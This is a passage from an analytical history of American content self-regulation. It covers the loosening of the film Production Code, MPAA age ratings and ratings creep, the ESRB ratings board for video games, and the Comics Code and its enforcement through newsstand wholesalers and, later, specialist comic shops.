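In January 1956, during the argument over *The Man with the Golden Arm*, Johnston set up a committee to study the code. Motion Picture Herald (1956) reported that the MPAA's board had approved a revised code after eleven months of work. The revision lifted the absolute ban on stories about drugs and relaxed the rules on abortion, prostitution, kidnapping and relationships between black and white characters. Twentieth Century-Fox was the first to benefit, with *A Hatful of Rain*, a 1957 film about a drug addict. A studio that had kept to the code could now compete on a subject that United Artists had briefly had to itself.

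The Code still forbade homosexuality as a subject. While Preminger was preparing to do without a seal, MGM was rewriting *Tea and Sympathy*, a play about a schoolboy whose classmates suspect him of being gay. Time's *The Censors* reported that the studio would make him merely "offbeat". The Harvard Crimson joked that the boy had become an introvert who didn't like sports. In 1961 the MPAA relaxed the ban for films that treated the subject with restraint.

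In the same year Shurlock gave seals to both of Preminger's films and said that refusing *The Moon Is Blue* had been a mistake. United Artists had applied for them because it wanted to reissue the films and sell *The Man with the Golden Arm* to television. Television had taken the studios' audience, but it had also become a market for films, which gave distributors a new reason to want the code office's approval.

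The next changes came through exceptions. *The Pawnbroker*, a film about a Holocaust survivor, contained two scenes with bare breasts. Shurlock's office rejected it, and its producers arranged to release it without a seal. In 1965 the MPAA voted six to three to overrule the office, on condition that the producers shorten the scenes. It called the film a "special and unique case".

Warner Bros. asked for another exception a year later. Shurlock had found the language in *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, a film about a warring married couple, unacceptable. Jack Valenti, a former aide to President Johnson, had become head of the MPAA in May 1966. According to Mid Century Cinema, he bargained over the dialogue line by line. The film lost "screw you" but kept "son-of-a-bitch." It got its seal, and the studio told parents in its advertisements that children would need an adult with them.

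In September 1966 Valenti replaced the old text. The Motion Picture Association's *Code of Self-Regulation* (1966) has ten short standards for film content, most of them matters of degree. It forbids "undue" exposure of the body, for example, and "excessive" cruelty to animals. The code office could require a film's advertising to carry the line "Suggested for Mature Audiences". Theatre owners gained six of the twenty seats on the appeals board, which had represented the studios. The 1966 text also kept an old rule that advertisements should not exploit a censorship dispute, which United Artists had done with *The Moon Is Blue*.

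The new code lists no fine for releasing a film without a seal. It says that producers do not submit every film, and that the seal shows the public which films have been reviewed. Three months later, MGM released *Blow-Up* without a seal. In November 1968 the association replaced the code with age ratings.

### Competition, taste and the law

Historians and people in the industry explain the decline differently. Koppes treats the studios as a cartel. Members of most cartels cheat by cutting prices, but a Hollywood studio could cheat by making a forbidden film, which the code office existed to prevent. On this view, Preminger's profits showed that a film-maker could defy the big companies and still succeed. Koppes says independent distributors handled the film, but its distributor, United Artists, belonged to the association. This strengthens his argument, because the cartel had failed to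 control one of its own members.

Other accounts put more weight on changing taste. Time's *When Bare Breasts Are Decent* said the 1966 code "merely ratifies" a change in American sensibilities that had already happened. In *How It All Began*, Valenti blamed both the upheaval in American morals and the studios' loss of authority over what films contained. *The Decline of the Code* cites the combined effect of the free-speech ruling, more liberal attitudes, foreign films, television and a few groundbreaking American films.

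Public taste clearly mattered. Herbert's play had found an audience across the country before anyone filmed it, and even a company with no rivals would probably have noticed. But taste cannot explain why United Artists defied the code in 1953 and 1955 while MGM was still softening *Tea and Sympathy*, because both companies were selling to the same public. United Artists had less to lose from a quarrel with the big theater chains and more to gain from offering independent producers creative freedom.

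It is harder to say whether competition could have had this effect without the two court rulings. The free-speech ruling added little to the earnings of *The Moon Is Blue*. Censors in several of the largest states had passed the film, and it had already played in more than 3,300 theatres when Judge Moser lifted the ban in Maryland. The ruling probably mattered more because it reduced the danger that such a hit would bring new censorship laws. That danger was the main reason the industry had a code.

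The antitrust ruling did more to help the film directly. Without it, Paramount and Warner Bros. would still have owned the two chains that took the film in New York and New Jersey. Each studio would have had to decide whether to show a competitor's version of a play that Breen had warned that studio not to film. They might have agreed, but that would have helped a competitor profit from breaking a rule they were keeping.

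The order of events fits this account. Attendance was already falling in 1951, when the association made the code stricter. The free-speech ruling came in 1952, and by early 1953 four of the five big companies had separated from their theatres. United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue* a few months later, and the association did not relax the written rules until 1956. But television was spreading fastest in those same years, so the order of events is not enough to fully separate its effect from that of the courts.

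Without the antitrust ruling, the studios would probably still have loosened the code as television cut into their income, but at a time that suited the largest of them rather than one that United Artists forced on them. From 1930 to 1934, they broke the code even though they owned their theatres, because they were all short of money and nobody stopped them. Owning the theatres allowed them to punish a single company that broke the code, but it could not make them keep a rule that most of them wanted to drop.

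## Age ratings in place of prohibitions: films and video games

On 1 November 1968 the MPAA stopped approving or rejecting films and began labeling them by age. G meant general audiences, and M, which grew out of the advisory label of 1966, meant mature audiences. Children under 16 needed a parent or guardian to see an R film and could not see an X film at all.

The association has changed the categories several times. In 1970 it raised the age limit to 17 and renamed M as GP, which became PG (parental guidance suggested) in 1972. It added PG-13 in July 1984, after complaints about violence in PG films such as *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*. PG-13 warns parents of younger children but does not restrict admission. NC-17 replaced X in September 1990.

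### The rulings of April 1968

By the mid-1960s the Supreme Court had made it hard for governments to ban films. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required censors to justify a ban, and to do so quickly. *Not Yet Rated* (Piepenburg, 2018) reports that the ruling invalidated censorship laws in several states, including New York and Kansas. Some cities then began restricting what children could see. In 1965 Dallas set up a board of nine unpaid members to decide which films were unsuitable for people under 16. A theatre that knowingly admitted an unaccompanied child to one of these films could be fined up to $200.

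The board classified *Viva Maria* as unsuitable without giving reasons. United Artists, the distributor, appealed along with the theatre, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968) because terms such as "sexual promiscuity" were too vague. The Court had heard that other places were using the ordinance as a model. It reasoned that a producer who couldn't tell what such a rule meant might avoid the risk by filming "nothing but the innocuous".

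The U.S. Supreme Court objected to the wording, so a city could try again with a clearer rule. On the same day, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court upheld a state law against selling people under 17 sexual material that was obscene for minors, even if adults could lawfully buy it. The defendant, Sam Ginsberg, owned a small convenience store on Long Island and had sold magazines to a 16-year-old boy, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

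In the payoff model, these rulings renewed the threat of legal control, but only over what children could see. Piepenburg writes that Valenti believed as many as forty local boards were ready to classify films, and Senator Margaret Chase Smith wanted a national system. A church representative who attended an industry planning session that year recalled in The Christian Century that Valenti gave film executives a choice between their own ratings and legal controls. Valenti's history on the MPAA's website also lists the April rulings among his reasons for introducing ratings. A looser Production Code would not have removed this threat, because a city could still have objected to children watching what the code now allowed. Age ratings addressed that objection and left film-makers free to make films for adults.

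### What a producer now risked

After 1968, a producer with strong content risked losing part of the audience rather than being refused a seal. In the payoff model, s now stands for the share of customers lost because of a stricter rating.

Breen's staff had negotiated over scripts, but the new ratings board watches finished films. A producer who dislikes a rating has to cut the film and resubmit it, as often as necessary, or appeal.

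PG-13 films earn far more at the box office than R films. Piepenburg counts 2,896 PG-13 films since 1995, which took nearly half of domestic revenue, and 4,883 R films, which took 27%, so the average PG-13 film earned about three times as much. The economists Ryan Lampe and Shaun McRae, whom Piepenburg cites, found a smaller gap for 2000 to 2011, when films rated G, PG or PG-13 averaged $67 million in the United States and films rated R or NC-17 averaged $34 million. Neither comparison shows what a producer would gain by cutting an R film to get a PG-13, because studios plan many of their most expensive films as PG-13 from the start.

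Producers do not always want the mildest rating. By 1980, the G rating had such a childish reputation that the makers of *Popeye* added a swear word to avoid it.

### Who enforces a film rating

Members of the association must submit their films and accept the ratings. Other producers can release a film unrated, but they may have trouble finding theatres to show it. Piepenburg, citing a 1981 newspaper article, says that about 85% of theatres refuse unrated films. The Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018) reports only that many chains refuse them.

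The association also reviews advertising. Its 2018 *CEO Letter*, on the MPAA's anniversary site, mentions more than 68,000 trailers, posters and other items in a year. It holds trademarks on all the rating symbols except the old X, so it can sue distributors who use them without permission. In the 1980s it sued over an uncut version of *I Spit on Your Grave* that carried an R.

Theatres have less reason to enforce age limits than to insist that films be rated, because each teenager they turn away is a lost sale. *The New Motion Picture Rating Code and Its Effects on Teenage Audiences* (Respress, 1973) surveyed high-school students in 30 states and 106 theatre owners. It concluded that teenagers had no trouble getting into restricted films, and that the system was effective for about a quarter of them. Many of the owners feared that local officials would prosecute them for showing restricted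 films. A mailed survey cannot show precisely how often under-age customers got in, but a 1970 study of New York had also found theatre staff admitting them.

### What became of X and NC-17

The association's members were wary of X from the beginning. Warner Bros., Paramount and Universal released their first X films through subsidiaries, as MGM had done with *Blow-Up*. Some serious films carried the rating, including *Midnight Cowboy*, which won the Academy Award for best picture. But the association had not registered the X as a trademark, so anyone could put it on a film without submitting the film for a rating. Pornographers did so, and the public came to associate X with their films.

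The association trademarked NC-17 and hoped it would let serious films for adults reach ordinary theatres. But many theatres refused to show NC-17 films, most media would not advertise them, and large video shops would not stock them. *Showgirls* got the widest release of any NC-17 film in 1995, opening in 1,388 theatres, but took in less than half of its $45 million budget.

Studios usually cut a film to avoid an X or NC-17 rating. The Los Angeles Times reports that the board had rated 29,791 films by 2018, of which nearly 58% were R and under 2% were X or NC-17. InsideHook puts the number of X and NC-17 films at 524. These figures count final ratings, so a film that producers cut to get an R is counted as an R. Appeals are rare, with 428 in fifty years, and a producer needs a two-thirds vote of the appeals board to win. In October 2022, CARA, the association's ratings office, announced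 that the appeals vote on *Infinity Pool* was tied, which left its NC-17 in place.

An NC-17 rating has much the same effect on a film that needs a wide cinema release as Breen's refusal of a seal once had. It matters less to a streaming service such as Netflix, which released *Blonde* with an NC-17 in 2022 after only a limited run in theatres.

### Ratings creep

If the board gives way a little each year to producers who want a milder rating, the same rating comes to allow stronger content, which is known as ratings creep.

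Thompson and Yokota (2004), in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, examined whether rating criteria had become less strict for films released between 1992 and 2003. They combined the association's ratings, and its stated reasons for them, with content scores from services that review films for parents, and concluded that the criteria had loosened. They also found a possible motive. Among films with the same rating, those that the board had rated for violence alone earned the most on average.

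In *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010) coded 855 top-grossing films from a longer period, 1950 to 2006. Violence and sex both became more explicit after 1968, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, and films with stricter ratings were generally more explicit. The overall rise does not prove ratings creep, which would require films with the same rating to have become more explicit.

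Gun violence provides a more direct comparison. Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues (2013), in *Gun Violence Trends in Movies*, sampled 945 films from the thirty biggest earners of each year between 1950 and 2012. For films from 1985 onwards, coders who did not know the rating or year counted five-minute segments in which someone fired a gun and hit a living target. R films averaged 2.15 such segments an hour, with no trend over time. G and PG films averaged 1.26, and their rate fell slightly. PG-13 films started at zero in 1985 and 1986, matched or passed R films from 2009, and were above the R average in 2012.

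The sample had only 166 PG-13 films over 28 years, about six a year, so the figure for any one year is uncertain. Accounts of the study differ on whether gun violence in PG-13 films doubled or tripled. Because it started so close to zero, the multiple matters less than the comparison with R films.

Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson (2017), in *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, found that PG-13 films stayed ahead of R-rated films in gun violence for three more years. In *G.I. Joe: Retaliation*, for example, nine of 22 segments contained gun violence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films* (2017) reports that PG-13 films rose from less than a third of the thirty biggest earners in 1985–87 to more than half in 2013–15, while R-rated films fell from 40% to 23%.

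But a count of shootings alone cannot show that the board relaxed its standard. The association's rule is that violence in a PG-13 film is generally not "both realistic and extreme or persistent". A film can follow that rule and still show dozens of shootings if they are unrealistic and bloodless. Romer and his co-authors found that PG-13 films tended to leave out blood and suffering, and often gave the guns to comic-book characters. Studios may have learned how much violence the existing rule allowed. Children would see the same violence either way, but in that case stricter enforcement would not reduce it unless the rule also changed.

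The competition here is between studios, because producers have no rival ratings board to take a film to. Once one studio has a hit with a bloodless PG-13 action film, a rival that makes a bloodier, R-rated one gives up the younger audience. The board's independence is open to question. The MPAA's chairman chooses its head, with the theatre owners' approval, and industry representatives dominate the appeals board. When *The Exorcist* got an R in 1973, the critic Pauline Kael wrote that a cheaper film would have got an X.

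### The industry's reply

The association's raters are parents who try to predict what most American parents would think of a film, and it rejects the idea that a rating should stand for a fixed amount of content. In his Senate testimony, *The film industry's voluntary movie rating system and why it has endured* (2001), Valenti compared raters to stock-market forecasters, who also have to make subjective judgements. He cited a survey in which 81% of parents with children under 13 found the ratings useful. His successor Charles Rivkin told the Los Angeles Times in 2018 that the association surveys parents and adjusts the system over time.

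On this view, some ratings creep is the system working as intended. The association's *American Parents Views on Movie Ratings 2025* (2025), a survey of 1,502 parents, gives this view some support. The parents agreed that graphic violence and sexual assault do not belong in a PG-13 film, but found less extreme violence more acceptable. However, the association commissioned the survey, and parents who accept such violence in general terms might not accept nine segments of gunfire in one film. Still, critics who want the 1985 standard back have to explain why it should outweigh what parents think now.

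The association had a weaker defence on marketing. In September 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, reported that studios had marketed R films to children. Valenti admitted that some of this marketing was indefensible, and within sixteen days the studios had sent the Senate twelve promises of reform. A bill before the Senate in 2001 would have let the FTC regulate such marketing, with fines of $11,000 a day. Valenti objected that the bill exempted producers who did not rate their films, which would give other producers a reason to stop rating theirs. The bill did not become law.

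### How video games got a ratings board

Nintendo, which dominated the American console market around 1990, had its own rules on game content, which did not bind its competitors. When the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* reached home consoles in September 1993, Nintendo's version replaced the blood with sweat. Its rival Sega put an age label on the game and let players unlock the blood with a code. After Sega's version outsold Nintendo's, Nintendo allowed blood in the sequel a year later.

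In December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games, where Nintendo and Sega attacked each other's conduct. Early in 1994, Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission if the industry did not produce an acceptable rating system. Game companies formed a trade association and set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which began work that September. Its strictest ratings are M (mature, for players aged 17 and over) and AO (adults only, 18 and over).

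For a boxed game, the publisher fills in a questionnaire and supplies footage that includes the most extreme content. Raters then choose an age category and a short description of what the game contains. Publishers agree by contract to accept penalties, and the board can fine them up to $1 million for hiding serious content.

Console makers and large retailers put more pressure on publishers than the fine does. A game cannot normally run on a console without the manufacturer's licence, and Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo have required ESRB ratings and refused AO games. Large retailers have done the same. In 2005 players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which had an M rating. The ESRB changed the rating to AO, the big chains stopped selling the game, and the publisher, Take-Two, replaced it with a version that lacked the scene. Two years later Take-Two toned down *Manhunt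 2* to get its rating lowered from AO to M, because Sony and Nintendo would not allow the original on their consoles.

The three console makers compete fiercely, but none of them has had much reason to drop its ban on games rated Adults Only (AO). Few publishers make such games for consoles, and a console maker that accepted them would have attracted complaints from legislators and parents. In the model, s is close to 1 and the likely m is small.

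### Shop audits and *Brown*

In its December 2009 report on marketing violent entertainment to children, the FTC found that the games industry did better than the film and music industries at limiting advertising aimed at children, displaying ratings and keeping restricted products from under-age buyers.

The last finding rests on tests in which the FTC sent teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops and cinemas without an adult. In 2000, 85% of them were able to buy an M-rated game. By 2009 the figure was 20%, compared with 28% for tickets to R-rated films and 72% for music CDs with a parental warning. The tests did not measure how many children played M-rated games that an adult had bought for them.

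Several states still wanted to write the age limits into law. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck down the ban 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court held that video games have the same free-speech protection as books and films, and that *Ginsberg* did not help California because it concerned sexual material. The majority cited the FTC's 2009 findings as evidence that voluntary enforcement was already doing much to keep minors from buying violent games.

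*Brown* removed most of the legal threat over violence, though states could still restrict the sale of sexual material to minors. In the FTC's tests, 13% of teenagers managed to buy M-rated games shortly before the ruling, and the figure was the same in 2012. This suggests that fear of legislation was not the only reason shops enforced the ratings, though a year is a short time to judge by. Retailers had already trained their staff and programmed their tills to prompt for identification. They also had little to gain from selling to teenagers, since a parent could buy the same game.

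### Downloaded games

When a game is downloaded, no shop assistant checks the buyer's age. Downloadable games also cost so little to publish that there are too many for any board to review by hand. In 2013 the ESRB and ratings bodies from other countries set up the International Age Rating Coalition, which rates games automatically from developers' answers to a questionnaire. The ratings bodies check some games afterwards and can correct their ratings. Google's app store and the consoles' online shops use the system, while Apple has its own.

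Online stores can require a rating for every game more easily than thousands of separate shops could. The rating is less reliable, though, because it starts with the developer's answers. A child's access depends mainly on whether a parent has switched on the controls and whether the account shows the child's real age, and the FTC's shop tests didn't measure either of these.

The old gatekeepers matter much less on personal computers, because a developer doesn't need a licence from a console maker. Steam, the largest PC game store, does not require an ESRB rating. Its owner, Valve, announced in 2018 that it would accept almost anything that was not illegal or "straight up trolling", and Steam has sold explicit sexual games since then. In July 2025 it removed some of them after pressure from payment companies, which had their own rules about what they would process.

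## The Comics Code and its distributors, 1954 to 2011

American comics publishers first adopted a code in 1948, six years before the longer-lasting Comics Code. At the time, 34 publishers were selling about 50 million comics a month, and prosecutors were calling for laws against selling crime, sex and horror comics to children. Some publishers responded by forming the Association of Comics Magazine Publishers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) reprints the association's six-point code, which banned scenes of sadistic torture and drawings of women wearing less than an ordinary bathing suit.

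Only 12 publishers joined the association, and they produced about a third of all comics. Some members then left because they thought their competitors' comics were inferior and did not want to be associated with them. William Gaines, who ran EC Comics, left because he would not meet the standards. By 1950 the association could no longer afford to review comics before publication, but the remaining members kept printing its seal on unreviewed comics.

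Publishers had little to fear from leaving, because wholesalers still took their comics and the legal threat was weak. In 1948 the Supreme Court overturned a state law against crime publications, according to the teaching site History Matters. Time's *Horror on the Newsstands* reports that New York's governor vetoed a comics bill the next year and that courts threw out a Los Angeles County ban. By 1953 the number of titles had more than doubled, to over 650, and a growing share dealt with crime and horror.

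### The hearings and Wertham's evidence

In the spring of 1954 Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which used his case studies to argue that comics were helping to make children delinquent. A Senate subcommittee held hearings on comics in New York that April and June, where both Wertham and William Gaines, the publisher of EC Comics, testified. In his testimony (*Testimony of William M. Gaines*), Gaines said he was the first American publisher of horror comics and was proud of them. A senator showed him an EC cover on which a man held an axe and a woman's severed head. Gaines said the cover was in good taste, but would have been in bad taste if the head were higher and the neck were dripping blood. The exchange made the front page of The New York Times.

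Wertham's evidence was less reliable than anyone at the hearings knew. Tilley (2013), a library scholar at the University of Illinois, reports that the notes in his archive did not match his book. *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, the Illinois News Bureau's summary of her findings, says Wertham changed children's ages, distorted what they said and left out other likely causes of their behaviour. Her article accuses him of fabricating some of the evidence.

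Her findings discredit the case studies, but they don't show that the Comics Code depended on them. Ash's *The Eye Is the Window for the Soul* (2025) describes a broad movement against comics that began well before Wertham's book. Mitchell's chapter *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013) cites a trade newsletter from March 1954 that listed more than twenty local campaigns. The senators didn't simply accept Wertham's view either. They reported that most experts doubted crime comics would make a well-adjusted child delinquent, but the senators still thought the risk too great to take.

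In its March 1955 report, the subcommittee rejected government censorship and left regulation to the industry (Library of Congress, 2022). It also warned that if self-regulation failed, "other ways and means" would be found. The hearings, local campaigns and falling sales had already been enough to make publishers adopt the new code five months earlier.

### What the 1954 code required

Gaines called the first meeting because he wanted publishers to fund research on whether comics caused delinquency and to fight legislation together. The nine publishers who came voted instead to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles. The ban would have ended his best-selling comics, and he walked out.

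The others founded the Comics Magazine Association of America in September 1954, with John Goldwater of Archie Comics as president. They hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to run the review office on a budget of $100,000 a year. By December, 28 of 31 publishers had joined.

The code had 41 provisions. Good had to triumph over evil in every story, and no comic could create disrespect for the police or government. The code banned vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead, as well as the words "horror" and "terror" in titles. The word "crime" could appear in a title, but not alone on a cover or in much larger letters than the other words. One clause banned anything contrary to the code's "spirit and intent", which gave Murphy much the same discretion that Joseph Breen had over films.

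Murphy and five reviewers read the original artwork before publication and later compared the printed comic with the pages they had approved. By late December they had rejected 126 stories and ordered changes to 5,656 panels, most often to the way artists had drawn women.

At a New York hearing in February 1955, Wertham produced a bullwhip and a throwing knife that he had ordered through an advertisement in a comic the office had approved. Murphy cancelled the advertisements, which had appeared in 47 comics. New York's legislature passed a law against crime and horror comics anyway, and by July twelve other states had banned such comics or restricted their sale. The code came too late to prevent legislation in those states, though it is sometimes credited with preventing it.

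### Why wholesalers could enforce it

A comic reached the public through a national distributor, a local wholesaler and a newsagent. The Senate report counted 13 distributors and about 950 independent wholesalers, plus 400 branches of the largest distributor, the American News Company. Newsagents received comics and magazines in mixed bundles and could return unsold copies. They had no time to read several hundred titles. Some told the senators that wholesalers held back the best-selling magazines if they refused crime comics, but the distributors denied this.

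So the wholesaler's decision mattered most, and a publisher could not afford to lose many wholesalers. The smallest practical print run was about 300,000 copies, and publishers said they needed to sell around 65% of a run, or 195,000 copies of the smallest one, to break even. Dell's vice-president, Helen Meyer, told the senators that most crime and horror comics sold fewer than 250,000 copies. A comic selling 250,000 would start to lose money if wholesalers responsible for 22% of its sales refused it. The payoff model leaves out this risk because it doesn't include the cost of printing unsold copies.

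Nyberg, a historian of the Comics Code, calls the wholesalers its "enforcement arm" because they agreed to handle only comics with the seal. Goldwater denied at the time that distributors would refuse comics without it, since that might have been illegal. Gaines's experience supports Nyberg, although wholesalers made exceptions for publishers they trusted.

Studio-owned theatres had played a similar part in the film industry, but most comics wholesalers did not belong to publishers. They cooperated for their own reasons. Comics were only part of their trade, and a local campaign against one lurid title could cause trouble for everything else in the bundle. The seal also saved them from reading the comics themselves. The arrangement left the association dependent on businesses it did not control.

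### What happened to EC

Gaines announced in September 1954 that he was dropping his crime and horror comics, a decision he said would cost him $250,000 a year. He replaced them with what he called a "clean, clean line" but stayed out of the association. Wholesalers would not take the new comics without the seal, and he joined near the end of the year. He said he had to choose between joining and closing his offices.

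Mitchell reports that Gaines's comics remained almost impossible to distribute even with the seal, and he spent ten months arguing with Murphy. Nyberg has found three versions of the final quarrel. In Gaines's own, Murphy's office objected to a story that showed a black astronaut with sweat on his face, then gave way when Gaines threatened to sue. In another, Gaines printed the story with the seal but without approval. In the third, told by his business manager, the quarrel was over a different story, about robots, which had offended Murphy's religious beliefs. Gaines resigned in October 1955, gave up comics and concentrated on *Mad*, which he published as a magazine, outside the code.

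Some people suspect that the larger publishers used the code to get rid of a competitor. The vote at Gaines's meeting fits that suspicion, since it would have hurt the other publishers much less than him. But Dell, the largest publisher, refused to join, and the others also had good reason to fear new laws and boycotts, so the code could have served both purposes.

### How much damage the code did

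According to Mitchell, the number of titles fell by about a fifth, from 364 in July 1954 to 293 in May 1956. (The Senate report lists 676 titles for the spring of 1954, but it evidently counted them differently, so comparing its figure with Mitchell's for 1956 would exaggerate the fall.) Sales dropped much further. The trade paper Printers' Ink put them at as many as 90 million copies a month in 1953, 50 million in July 1955 and 40 million at the end of that year.

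The ban on horror cannot account for all of the fall in sales. Estimates from 1954 put sales of crime and horror comics at 15 to 20 million copies a month. Losing all of those sales would explain at most 20 million of the 50 million copies lost. But the Senate report put total sales in 1953 at only 68 million, and if that figure is right, they could explain more than half of the fall. The code may also have driven away readers of other genres by making those comics duller, but nobody measured that.

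Television was spreading quickly in these years and competed for the same children. *Newsstand Period 1922*, a history of comics distribution, dates the decline of newsstand sales to 1952, before the code existed. That year the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against American News, whose subsidiary ran the country's biggest chain of newsstands and stocked only magazines that American News distributed exclusively. The chain opened its stands to other distributors in 1955, and American News shrank from a national business to a regional one.

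Other large distributors failed between 1955 and 1957, and American News then collapsed. According to the comics publisher TwoMorrows, dozens of publishers went under in the same years. Most of the recorded drop in sales had happened by the middle of 1955, so the distributors' failures explain the later closures better than they explain the first loss of readers. EC is the clearest case of a company the code itself helped destroy.

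### How Dell stayed outside

Dell sold more comics than any other publisher and never joined either association. According to *Testimony of Mrs. Helen Meyer, Vice President, Dell Publications*, the company had 15% of the industry's titles but about 32% of its sales, and its average comic sold 800,000 copies an issue. Many Dell comics starred Donald Duck, Bugs Bunny and other film characters.

Meyer explained that a shared seal would have made Dell "an umbrella for the crime comic publishers". Parents would have seen the same mark on *Donald Duck* and on a murder story, and the murder story would have benefited. Walt Disney and the other owners of Dell's characters also supervised the company more strictly than any association could, because they would have withdrawn the characters if Dell had misused them.

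After the 1954 code took effect, some people assumed that Dell's comics were bad because they lacked its seal. Dell responded in March 1955 by printing a "Pledge to Parents", in which it said that its own trademark guaranteed clean entertainment. Wholesalers kept carrying Dell's comics and those of Gilberton, which published *Classics Illustrated* and denied that it made comics. Refusing Dell would have pleased nobody and cost the wholesalers about a third of their comics sales.

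A citizens' committee in Cincinnati that rated comics in 1956 found something objectionable in 105 of 203 with the code's seal, but in only 10 of 65 without it. This suggests that parents had reason to trust some publishers outside the code. Dell could do without the code because it did not want to print what the code prohibited, but EC did want to print such material and could not get its comics to newsstands.

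### Underground comics and Spider-Man

When the code was new, The Christian Century asked how long publishers would keep to it if others ignored it and made money. For more than a decade, wholesalers prevented that. In the 1960s, artists such as Robert Crumb began to draw comics for adults about sex, drugs and politics. Rogers writes in *Comic Books* that these underground comics bypassed newsstands and were sold through record stores, alternative bookshops and a growing number of comic shops.

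Underground comics showed that a comic could find buyers without a wholesaler, and Rogers thinks they encouraged the big publishers to take on more political subjects. They didn't take much business from Superman comics, since few of their readers were children. Sellers still faced prosecution, and in 1970 New York courts convicted two people for selling an issue of Crumb's *Zap Comix*.

In 1971 Marvel published three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* about drug abuse without the seal. According to the association's files, which Nyberg has studied, Marvel had asked for permission and the association had refused, but the request led it to review the code. Publishers agreed on a new version in December 1970 and brought it into force on 1 February 1971, before the Spider-Man issues came out. The same day, they held a special meeting to reprimand Marvel, whose representative promised that it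 would publish nothing else without the seal. This account differs from the familiar version, often told by Marvel's editor Stan Lee, in which Marvel's defiance forced the association to modernise.

The new code relaxed the rules on crime and sex and allowed horror stories again, though still not the word "horror" in a title. The association added rules on depicting drugs after the dispute. Marvel's request therefore mattered more to the wider revision than its defiance did, though the defiance helped change the rule on drugs. Breaking that rule was also unlikely to bring new censorship laws, because officials welcomed the breach. Deverell points out in *This isn't a mudhole… It's an operating table* that Marvel was working with government authorities on its anti-drug stories.

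DC, Marvel's main rival, soon used the new freedom to publish its own drug story in *Green Lantern/Green Arrow*, and both companies started new horror series. Publishers had relaxed their standards together, and the wholesalers still wanted the seal.

### Shops that could not return comics

In the early 1970s Phil Seuling, a New York convention organiser, found another way to sell comics. He collected orders from the few shops that specialised in comics and bought directly from publishers. The shops could not return unsold copies, but in exchange they got a bigger discount and received their comics sooner and in better condition, which mattered to collectors.

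An example with invented numbers shows why publishers agreed. Suppose a comic sells 100,000 copies on newsstands, and newsagents return a third of what they receive. The publisher has to print 150,000 copies and gets nothing for 50,000 of them. If shops place firm orders for 100,000, the publisher can print exactly that many and share the saving with the shops. The shops now carry the risk of unsold copies, but they know their regular customers and can order accordingly.

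Firm orders also made small print runs practical. Publishers had to spread a newsstand comic across the whole country, with about three copies for each newsagent. With firm orders, a comic for a few thousand devoted readers could make money if shops ordered enough copies in advance. New publishers such as Eclipse and Comico could therefore enter the market without attracting a mass audience or satisfying a wholesaler.

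Sales through specialist shops, known as the direct market, rose from 6% of Marvel's gross sales in 1979 to 50% in 1985, according to figures that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. By the early 1990s they made up more than 80% of all comics sales, according to Rogers. The number of shops grew much more slowly than their share of Marvel's sales, from about 200 in 1977 to 500 in 1987, according to an estimate Deverell cites. Each shop may have been selling more, but the newsstand trade was also shrinking, which alone would have raised the shops' share.

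Such shops had not appeared in the 1950s, despite clear demand for comics that newsstands refused. Caplan's explanation is that the readers were children, who depended on their parents for money and for a lift to the shop. In his account, specialist shops became profitable once enough adults were buying comics. This is plausible, though Seuling's terms mattered too, because a small shop paying newsstand prices would have had a harder time. If Caplan is right, the audience had to change before competition could weaken the Code.

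DC tested the new market with *Swamp Thing*, a horror series. In 1984 the code office rejected issue 29, and DC decided to stop submitting the series. The seal appeared for the last time on issue 30. An editor told readers that orders from comic shops had risen by 50% in six months. The writer Alan Moore had taken over the series earlier that year, and his stories probably explain much of the rise. Even so, losing the seal did no obvious harm in the shops.

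Publishers soon divided their output, sending superhero comics for general readers to the code office and selling more adult work, such as DC's *Watchmen* and *The Dark Knight Returns*, through comic shops without the seal. Marvel published some of its adult comics under a separate imprint, Epic. Like the film studios that had released unsealed films through subsidiaries, the publishers kept the seal only where it was useful.

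Comic shops could not return a comic that offended their neighbours, and the police could still charge them with obscenity. In 1986 Diamond, a large distributor to the shops, demanded in a memo that publishers identify adult content when they took orders. Diamond also suggested that publishers accept returns from shops that feared for their reputation. Lone Star Comics in Texas began requiring a parent's approval before selling mature comics to children, and let parents return unsuitable ones for credit. DC started labelling some comics "suggested for mature readers".

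### Bargaining with the reviewer

Competition also affected the comics that still went to the code office. Greenberger recalls in *Thoughts on the Comics Code* that Holly Munter reviewed DC's comics while he was an editor there. When she objected to something, he would phone and point to a more gruesome image that a competitor had already published.

An argument like this can loosen a code without any change to its text. Once the reviewer has approved a bloody panel for one publisher, she has to explain why another can't print something similar. If she approves that too, the next editor can cite both. Comics editors had an extra advantage in the 1980s because, if the reviewer refused, the publisher could move the series to comic shops and stop submitting it for review.

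Greenberger doesn't say how often the argument worked, and his account is one editor's memory, written years later. He says Munter had lost her enthusiasm for the job by the time she left. Deverell describes a publisher winning with a different argument. A 1987 issue of Marvel's *Power Pack* told the story of a child who dies of a cocaine overdose, and its cover showed young heroes carrying what looked like a dead child. The code did not allow a dead child on a cover, but Marvel persuaded the reviewers that the child was only unconscious.

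By then only four publishers, Archie, DC, Harvey and Marvel, were active in the association. The association depended on the companies it was supposed to restrain, and losing any one would have been serious.

### The 1989 revision and the last members

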